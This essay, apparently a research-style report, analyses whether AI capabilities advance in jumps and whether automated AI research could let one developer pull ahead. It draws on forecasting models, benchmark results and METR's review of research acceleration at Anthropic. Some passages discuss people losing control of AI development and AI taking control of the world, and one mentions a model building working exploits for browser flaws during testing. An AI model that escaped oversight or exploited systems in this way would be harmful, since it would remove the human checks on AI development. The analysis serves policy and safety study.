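The speed of Atlantic crossings jumped for a different reason. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the record ocean liner. Planes had been getting faster since 1903 but could not affect the record until they had the range to cross the ocean. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, when they cut the time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that anyone watching the steady rise in rocket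 speeds could have predicted this jump.

Some of the jumps had little practical value. The SS Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable made sending a 140-character message much faster, but a ship would have been quicker for anything over about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend in single features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 in other measures. A jump in one feature is therefore weak evidence of a jump in overall usefulness.

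The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither contained a jump of even ten years' progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the default chance of a large jump "quite low" and finds the arguments that AGI is a special case "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

These figures are less relevant to a race than they seem, because the study ignored any jump worth less than ten years of progress, and a developer whose nearest rival is six months behind does not need a jump that large to pull away. Even in chess, one of the smoothest trends, the best program in 2008 was four years ahead of the trend. Jumps also tended to come with a change of pace. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this was a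 quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a developer that made a jump might continue to make fast progress.

### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Google DeepMind's safety researchers make a similar forecast, and their plans depend on it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. They don't assume that capabilities rise smoothly over time. If AI took over the research and research effort rose a hundredfold in a month, capabilities could leap that month without violating the assumption. A rival without those extra resources would still see a leap.

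Shah and colleagues' approach can tolerate some surprises, as long as they are rare, each affects only a narrow set of abilities, and AI doesn't go from hopeless to reliable at a dangerous task in one step. Under those conditions, developers could test each model and prepare for the next one before it arrived.

One of their arguments is that thousands of people are working on many separate problems in AI. If progress requires solving all of them, then after a breakthrough on one, the others will still limit progress. If one solution can replace another, lucky breaks tend to average out. They cite AI Impacts' historical count as evidence that this happens in practice, so the two forecasts are not independent.

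They also cite studies that predicted the broad test scores of larger language models from those of smaller ones. One study predicted average performance on 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power used for the larger model. Another study's predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points when extrapolated to ten times the computing power. An error that large can be the difference between clearly failing a test and comfortably passing it, so progress that is smooth by this standard could still surprise developers.

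The objection that Shah and colleagues find most convincing is that AI might reach a threshold of coherent reasoning at which many new abilities appear together. Step-by-step reasoning is a modest precedent, because telling a model to write out its reasoning helps only if the model is large enough. But scores with written-out reasoning rise smoothly as models grow, and the threshold is the size at which they overtake the scores without it. Shah and colleagues add that thresholds exist in many fields but jumps are rare, so they expect crossing a threshold to have little effect.

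That conclusion is too quick, because although most thresholds may cause no jump, they played a part in several of the biggest jumps that Grace describes, including the atomic bomb, the transatlantic flight and the missile. The size of the jump depends on how much unused ability has built up before the threshold is crossed. Planes had been getting faster for 16 years before they had enough range to cross the Atlantic. AI that writes programs far faster than people do, but makes too many mistakes to work alone, might have a similar reserve of speed that becomes useful once it is reliable enough. As with the missile, people could foresee such a jump if they tracked the two abilities separately.

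### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have already argued at length about whether language models improve in jumps. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which large models had and small ones lacked. They wrote that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the small models' results. If they were right, the next model might have abilities that nobody predicted.

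Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the tests. In a large collection of tasks, most of the apparent jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions or tasks that gave credit only for an exact answer. For example, a model that gets each digit of a five-digit number right half the time will get the whole number right about 3% of the time. If it gets each digit right 90% of the time, it will get the whole number right 59% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, the curves became smoother. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues showed that they could accurately predict abilities on Wei's list. Earlier studies had looked at so few models, spread over such a wide range of sizes, that a smooth rise could look like a sudden jump.

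Shah and colleagues, who review this work, found only a few cases in which accuracy rose from chance to above 90% in one step. This happened with GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and with GPT-4 on a task chosen because it misled language models. In both cases developers had increased the training computation about tenfold, so part of the jump may exist only because nobody tested a model in between.

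Later work therefore supports the critics on whether jumps are predictable. The jumps still matter, because users often need the exact answer. A bank, for example, cannot use an account number with only four of its five digits correct. Shah and colleagues also suspect that hindsight plays some part in the smooth curves, because researchers may see the jump first and then choose a measure that smooths it out.

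### One test and many tests in 2026

The best score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games, was 0.50% when ARC Prize released it in March 2026. By July it was about 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions.

Broader measures showed no comparable jump. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model a score of 167. Thirteen months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150, so the best score rose at about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since September 2024. On a second index, from the company Artificial Analysis, Astra and OpenAI's previous model both scored 61, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

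An AI's score on one test can shoot up while an index that averages many tests rises steadily. Suppose an AI's skill increases by one point every month, and it solves a problem once its skill reaches the problem's difficulty. On a test with problems spread evenly between difficulty 50 and 56, its score rises from 0% to 100% in the six months after its skill reaches 50. Now suppose there are ten such tests, with the second covering difficulties from 56 to 62, the third from 62 to 68, and so on. In each half-year, the score on one test goes from 0% to 100% and the other nine scores stay the same. The average of all ten rises by ten percentage points every half-year for five years.

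Test makers usually choose problems that current models cannot solve, because a test that every model passes is useless for comparing them. Scores on a new test therefore tend to start near zero and rise quickly once models become able to solve its problems. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is real progress, but we should expect such a rise even if general ability is improving smoothly.

An index is good evidence about AI's general ability, but it can't reliably show whether AI has just acquired one particularly dangerous skill. If the seventh test in the example consisted of breaking into power stations, the average would still rise by its usual ten points in the half-year when AI learned to do it.

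Scores can even jump without a new model. Astra scored 62.7% when the test wiped its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% when it could keep that reasoning. The model was the same in both runs, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Shah and colleagues worry that people outside the laboratory might discover this kind of improvement for a model already on sale. Its users would then suddenly have abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

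### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented Astra to reporters on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he told them that when people looked back and asked when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model", and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Four days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, a chipmaker and one of OpenAI's main partners, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

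Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman also said AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had originally predicted. This concession matters more for the idea of a dividing line, because even the person announcing AGI could not point to the day it began.

There had been earlier announcements. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, notes in a 2026 essay that serious people had already declared AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. She attributes this disagreement to AI's "jagged" abilities, meaning that it is far better at some things than at others. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a preschool child to that of a graduate, it might have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time.

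ARC Prize refused to call Astra AGI, but it did not change its standard after the model did well. Its president, Greg Kamradt, described Astra as the best model ARC Prize had ever tested, but wrote that the organisation had made clear when it launched the test that full marks would not prove AGI.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition of AGI or a test for it. The society, which represents researchers in the field, assessed Astra against a long list of proposed tests and stressed that none of them is generally accepted. Its only evidence on Alan Turing's conversation test came from earlier GPT models. One of the newer tests, proposed by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, consists of ten very different tasks. They would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

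The society also warns against combining the achievements of several systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. A company's systems might together meet a definition of AGI even if no single one did, as in Drexler's picture.

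The public evidence that Astra is AGI is weakest on OpenAI's own definition, which concerns paid work. OpenAI's GDPval test has tasks from 44 occupations, but the Tech Trenches newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* found no GDPval result in Astra's launch announcement or the accompanying safety document. Live Science reports that Astra ranked significantly lower on Artificial Analysis's version of the test than its predecessor had. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on another test, which involves automating office procedures with many steps. None of this proves that Astra is not AGI, and GDPval covers only isolated tasks, not whole jobs. But showing that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work would require much better evidence.

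Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did nothing he could not do himself, although it was faster.

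### When AGI had a price

For a few years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI paid its partner Microsoft part of its revenue, and the payments would stop once OpenAI reached AGI. Tech Trenches recounts press reports that the companies' 2023 contract tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit.

A profit figure is easier to check than a claim about intelligence, but it doesn't show whether a company has built AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular narrow product, or build AGI and earn little because rivals sold something similar for less.

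On 27 April 2026 the two companies changed the deal so that OpenAI's payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". When reporters at the Astra briefing asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI has become a marketing term. Sam Altman had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

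The history of the clause is some evidence that AGI is a poor threshold for an agreement. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake had good reason to define AGI precisely, and they eventually removed it from the payment terms. They may have removed it for other commercial reasons, so the evidence is not strong. But governments negotiating a treaty on AGI would have the same difficulty defining it, with more parties and less trust.

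Removing the clause also changed what an AGI announcement means. Under the old terms, OpenAI could have saved money by declaring AGI, and Microsoft would have had good reason to dispute the claim. OpenAI can now welcome the "AGI era" without anyone having to prove or disprove that AGI has arrived.

### Narrower milestones

Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away and turns out to have no clear edge when you are inside it. She recommends that people who expect AI to change the world abruptly should name the particular milestone that they think will do it, and explain why. She suggests four:

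- AI that fully automates AI research, which could start an intelligence explosion.
- AI that is as adaptable as people, which could destroy huge numbers of jobs for good.
- AI that is self-sufficient, and so no longer needs people to supply its energy or chips.
- AI that is conscious or deserves moral consideration for some other reason, which should change how we treat it.

These are more useful than AGI because each comes with a reason to care about it, but not all of them are easier to recognise. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so the fourth might be even harder to date than AGI. Consciousness also has little to do with which developer is ahead.

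Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. The AIs would need robots to maintain power stations and data centres, mine pure quartz, turn it into chips and construct new buildings to house the chips. They would also have to invent replacements for whatever ran out. In early 2026, Cotra thought AIs might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

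Cotra prefers this milestone to AGI because it exposes real disagreement. Two people can agree that "we have AGI already" while one expects AI to run a whole industrial economy by 2036 and the other finds the idea absurd. The milestone is also directly relevant to the fear that AI will kill everyone, since an AI that did so before it was self-sufficient would soon lose its power supply.

Nobody could test for self-sufficiency directly, because the test would require removing all the people. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few people still working are essential. Self-sufficiency is also a late milestone. She accepts that AI could take control of the world while it still relied on people for some physical work. By the same reasoning, a country could use AI to defeat its rivals long before the AI could operate without people.

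AI developers set narrower thresholds for individual dangers, using a method that Shah and colleagues describe. A developer first works out which abilities a model would need before someone could use it to cause severe harm. It then finds tests for those abilities, chooses a warning score, and forecasts when its models will reach that score so it can prepare safeguards in time.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is an example. A model crosses this threshold when it can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, largely by itself. Business Standard reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to do so. During testing, it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser. In response, OpenAI restricted the model's most dangerous abilities to a small group of approved users, whereas the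 announcement of the AGI era had no definite consequence.

A threshold of this kind, like a speed limit, can be useful even if capabilities don't jump when a model crosses it. Its main weakness is that the developer chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its own product has crossed. Separate thresholds also cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, so a model could stay below all of them and still be dangerous in some other way.

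## Is automated AI research the line that matters?

Many people who no longer see AGI as a dividing line still expect one when AI research is automated. Narayanan draws his line at a closed loop of self-improvement, Toner includes fully automated AI research in her list of milestones, and the AI Futures Project bases its whole forecast on it.

Automated AI research is an appealing place to draw the line because an AI that does AI research affects how soon the next AI arrives. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that such automation would compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. The AI could be useless at law or plumbing because, as Yudkowsky said of Good's argument, it need not be better than people at everything.

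ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some AI companies apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any help that AI gives in improving models, while others apply it only to AI that improves them autonomously. By the looser definition, the industry crossed this line long ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. So it is more useful to ask when AI's help would make progress keep speeding up.

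### The condition for runaway growth

Let A be the quality of a developer's AI software, meaning how much capability it gets out of a given amount of hardware, and let L be the research effort that goes into improving it. A standard model from the economics of innovation then gives:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is lower if researchers often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves every time the software doubles in quality.

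As long as people do the research, L depends on hiring. If AI does it, L rises with A, because better software means more or better artificial researchers on the same computers. If L is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

For example, suppose β is 1. If λ is 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. If λ is 0.7, each doubling multiplies it by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81. This difference compounds, so if the first doubling takes six months in both cases, the tenth takes less than two months in the first case and more than three years in the second.

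Taken literally, the first case implies infinitely many doublings in less than four years, because each takes 13% less time than the one before. No real process can do this, and λ or β would have to change as the software approached the limits of its hardware. The model is therefore more useful for judging whether an explosion would start than how far it would go.

In the second case, the growth rate falls by only about a fifth with each doubling when AI does the research, whereas it would fall by half with a fixed number of human researchers. Automation therefore speeds up progress even when λ is too low for an explosion, so evidence that AI has made research faster does not by itself show that λ is greater than β.

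Nobody has measured these exponents directly for automated AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used values of λ/β from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. An explosion needs a value above 1, so their range includes both outcomes. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. On these numbers, "yes" is at best slightly more likely than "no", and the estimates rest on judgement as much as data.

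### Researchers without laboratories

In the model, research effort rises in proportion to software quality. This may overstate the effort, because automated researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. A developer whose software suddenly became twice as efficient could run twice as many automated researchers, but they might have to share the same number of experiments.

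Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and experiments, so that doubling both doubles the effort but doubling only one multiplies it by about 1.41. If a shortage of computing power fixes the number of experiments, effort rises only with the square root of A. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by about 0.76 instead of 1.15, so growth slows instead of accelerating, even though the researchers are as good as before.

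The number of experiments would probably not stay fixed. Better software often reduces the computation an experiment needs, and a laboratory that needs half as much to train a small test model can train twice as many. If the computation needed per experiment falls as fast as the number of artificial researchers grows, the original condition applies again. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at close to full size, and those tests get bigger as the best models do.

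A developer can also buy more chips, which raises research effort whatever λ and β are. Growth would then depend partly on how fast the developer can raise money and its suppliers can build factories, so chip supply matters even to people who think software could improve explosively.

### The last tenth of the work

The model also treats research as a single activity that AI either does or doesn't do. But research includes thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next, and AI will not learn to do all of these at the same time.

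If AI does 90% of the work on a project instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the project takes a tenth as long. That tenfold speedup is the most possible with this split, however good the AI is at its share. If AI does 99% of the work, the limit is a hundredfold.

If the automated share of research rises by ten percentage points every year, research can be at most twice as fast after five years as it was at the start, five times as fast after eight, and ten times as fast after nine. In the tenth year the limit disappears. Steady progress in automation would look unimpressive for most of a decade and then have an enormous effect. This is the best argument that AI has a dividing line even if its capabilities improve without a jump.

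The effect is less sharp if the AI also takes some time. The table compares an AI that does its share instantly with one that does it 20 times as fast as people.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up if AI is instant | Speed-up if AI is 20 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 17 |
| 100% | no limit | 20 |

With the slower AI, going from 90% to full automation makes research about three times as fast, a large speedup but not an intelligence explosion by itself.

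These limits assume that everyone freed from the automated work can help with the rest, but a hundred programmers could not choose next month's experiment a hundred times as fast as one. On the other hand, a laboratory might find ways to avoid the work that still needs people. If experiments were cheap enough, it could try every promising idea instead of having someone pick the best one.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that judging which goals to pursue is proving the hardest part of AI research to automate. The company's model Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, and could often find its own way of solving an engineering problem, but it was much worse at choosing goals. RAND's *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes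 that no AI system that developers have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

The overall speed of AI research may come to depend on how quickly AI acquires good research judgement. This might happen slowly, because developers find out whether a research programme was a good idea only after months of work, so they get few examples to train on. Nobody knows how long it will take, so there is little basis for assuming that the last tenth of research will take as long to automate as the tenth before it.

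But dangerous acceleration could come before full automation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the overall argument ignored the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. The table supports METR's point, since AI that does 90% of the work can make research several times as fast.

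### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic has published more about its own automation than other developers, although its figures measure different things and are easy to misread.

Anthropic's automation index, published in September 2026, measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". According to ABC News, this means Claude can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level instruction, with people still supervising. Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, and noted that its own models made the ratings.

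The two figures are only six months apart, so they are weak evidence of the shape of a curve, and the tasks that Claude leads first are presumably the easiest to hand over. A straight line through the two figures would reach 100% in early 2028. Benjamin Todd, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

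The index also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If it were a share of working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly, that alone would make research about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from the other 74%, where people lead and Claude helps.

Anthropic's programmers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note on this figure, METR (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models implied that each researcher's output had more than doubled. In one such model, researchers originally spend half their time on code, so producing eight times the code and the same amount of everything else multiplies their output by about 2.8, the square root of eight. The assumption about the code is a big one, because AI can easily write 50 lines where a person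 would have written ten. Even a real doubling of each researcher's output would not double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power.

The most dramatic figure comes from informal polls and interviews in which Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

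Bottlenecks can make the overall speedup much smaller than the speedup on individual tasks. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would be only about twice as fast. Anthropic's employees could therefore overestimate the company's speedup by a factor of six even if they were right about the tasks they had in mind.

OpenAI has published a milestone instead of a rate. In September 2026 it said it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and decide which tasks are worth doing. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

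### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about speed. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The data included test scores for unreleased models and records of training computation and staff numbers. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

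METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

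METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be advancing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as that. METR was told that most of this help came from AI assisting people, and that AI had made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

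This was more than many specialists had expected. Mowshowitz recounts that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's own estimates had also been lower. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It later gave figures of at least 1.5 and then 1.7 in documents accompanying two new models. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

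Anthropic has a formal threshold for this danger in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic disclosed in its amended S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. A few days later METR published its study, and Ajeya Cotra, who works there, said that on her reading Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

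In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. If METR is right, Anthropic may have gone some months without noticing that its models had crossed a threshold meant to give advance warning, even though it was looking for the crossing.

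### How much to trust the doubling

METR could not publish much of its case because the agreement let Anthropic redact anything that was not public, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

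His reason is plausible, but it doesn't make the hidden evidence any stronger for those who cannot see it. The evidence also might not settle much. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own team still disagreed about how to combine it.

The published evidence is sensitive to how it is analysed. Under other reasonable choices, METR's benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1, which is barely any acceleration, to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the older scores were too low, that would weaken the finding, because ordinary progress afterwards would look like acceleration.

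The index is also skewed towards tasks with answers that are easy to check. AI research is full of such tasks, since a program either runs or doesn't, so AI may have got much better at them without improving as much at work where quality is a matter of opinion. METR also says the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world, which is an error in the other direction.

Another difficulty is that the case depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz, who finds the study convincing and alarming, grants that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one step up, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. We would expect a single step if Anthropic's staff had simply started using AI heavily, which would raise research effort once. It would not show that the growth condition is met, because an explosion requires the growth rate to keep rising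 as the software improves. METR did see signs that some growth rates had increased further, but one year of faster progress is too short to distinguish λ = 1.2 from λ = 0.7.

Some critics attribute Anthropic's progress to money, objecting that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball reports that the sceptics included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity. Ball, who also works for OpenAI but says he is writing only for himself, points out that METR ruled out only the computing power used for training. Anthropic also needs computing power to run the models that write its code, design experiments and produce training data, and every leading developer has greatly expanded this use since METR's baseline period.

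This is a good objection to the idea that the loop is closed, but not to the claim that AI is doing the work. In the model, L can rise because better software makes each chip more productive, or because the developer buys more chips to run artificial researchers. Both speed up progress, but only the first can continue without more money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company can keep buying research effort for a while, but not at an ever-increasing rate.

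METR looked for obstacles that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, including shortages of computing power, data and new ideas, and saw no evidence of significant ones. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

The evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research substantially, and a factor between 1.3 and 2 seems easier to defend than anything higher. That is a remarkable change in a year, but it is far less than years of progress in months, and the evidence covers only one company.

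### Weak and strong recursion

Ball thinks people who fear recursive self-improvement are conflating two processes. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input in making more and better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the material for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball believes this has never happened. Even humans don't qualify, because each generation passes knowledge to its children but does not design better brains for them.

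He regards METR's study as undeniably good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on "well-specified tasks", and he suspects that people usually specified them to pursue aims that managers had set. Anthropic's and METR's own descriptions support this view. Claude is weakest at choosing goals, and most of the speed-up comes from helping people.

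His employer, OpenAI, is also using AI to build AI, so it would benefit if governments accepted this distinction. But he still sees reason to worry. He expects weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year or so than anyone has seen, with greater risks in fields such as biology and code-breaking. He supports outside evaluators inside the largest companies, compulsory disclosure of serious incidents, and laws to keep people in control of AI development. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI because he thinks it would also block research that makes AI safer.

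Weak and strong recursion are clearly different at the extremes, but the change from one to the other could be gradual, which makes it hard to draw a line between them. A laboratory might start by having a manager approve every experiment that an AI proposes. A year later, the manager might approve a month of experiments at a time. A year after that, the manager might just tell the AI to make the next model better and read a summary at the end. The first arrangement is weak recursion and the last is close to strong recursion.

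"Autonomously" is therefore a matter of degree, as it was in Aguirre's account of AGI. Anthropic's index already counts tasks that Claude does from start to finish after a high-level instruction. If those instructions become broader each year, the company could move from one kind of recursion to the other without any result that looked like a breakthrough. Elon Musk described something like this in March 2026, when he said people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as his company xAI improved its models.

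The distinction between weak and strong recursion is also less useful for predicting speed than one might expect. If AI works 20 times as fast as people, research goes about 17 times as fast when AI does 99% of it and 20 times as fast when AI does all of it. The 99% case is still weak recursion if people use their remaining 1% to choose the goals. Strong recursion could be slow. An AI might design its successor without help, and the successor might do the same, but each generation could take longer than the last because λ was less than β or the laboratory had run out of chips.

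The distinction is much more useful for judging whether people keep control. A person who makes 1% of the decisions can still stop a project or change its direction, if that 1% includes the important decisions and the person understands them well enough to refuse. Once nobody is in that position, the current model is the only remaining check on the next one. A rule requiring people to choose the goals and approve each new training run would address that danger, though it would do little to slow progress.

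The growth condition is more relevant to whether one developer could pull away, because it determines whether an advantage in AI research produces ever-faster progress. Outsiders currently have little chance of checking whether it holds. Sarma and colleagues found that no leading laboratory or major chipmaker systematically reports how much of its research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in its models comes from AI's ideas. The first figure would show how near a developer was to the steep part of the bottleneck curve. With all three figures from several generations of models, researchers could begin to estimate λ and β instead of guessing them.

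## Do leads between developers grow or close?

A developer's advantage can grow even if its rivals stay the same number of months behind. Suppose a follower always matches the leader's AI four months later. The gap in capability between them is then the amount the leader's AI improved over the last four months, so it widens if progress speeds up.

### Four months on three paths

If capability grows linearly, a developer with a four-month lead stays ahead by the same amount, but the ratio between its capability and its rival's falls towards one as both improve. If capability doubles every four months, the same lead keeps the developer twice as capable as its rival.

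On a third path, capability would become infinite at a date T. Capability at date t is A = C/(T − t), where C is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With time in months, a leader four months ahead is 1 + 4/(T − t) times as capable as the follower.

The table shows the leader's ratio on all three paths. For linear growth, it assumes the leader had already been improving for two years at the date in the first row.

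| Months before T | Linear growth | Doubling every four months | Growth towards a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.20 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 2 | 5 |

The model of automated research gives this path if λ = β + 1. Neither the model nor the formula can hold all the way to the limit.

### When copying outweighs growth

Real followers also copy the leader. Suppose copying halves the gap between them, measured in doublings of capability, every four months. A leader that starts four times as capable (two doublings ahead) would be only twice as capable (one doubling ahead) after four months.

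Under steady doubling, both developers improve at the same rate by their own efforts, so any copying shrinks the ratio between their capabilities. A leader that starts twice as capable is 1.41 times as capable after four months and 1.19 times after eight. If the leader has more chips or better staff, some of the gap can last. For example, if the leader's own efforts double its capability every four months and the follower's own efforts double its capability every six, the ratio settles at about 1.4.

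As capability approaches a vertical limit at time T, better AI also brings faster growth, which tends to widen the gap. If x is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's, and a is the rate of copying, a small gap changes at time t at the rate x/(T − t) − ax. The follower gains on the leader as long as a is greater than 1/(T − t), meaning that copying alone would halve the gap in less time than the leader's capability would take to double at its current growth rate.

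If copying takes four months to halve the gap, the lead shrinks until a little under six months before the limit, then grows. A ratio of 1.33 a year before the limit would fall to about 1.2, then rise to only about 1.5 with a month to go. Without copying, it would reach 5. A leader on this path would therefore gain a great deal from stopping the copying, even if it could not improve its own AI any faster.

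### What "twice as capable" can mean

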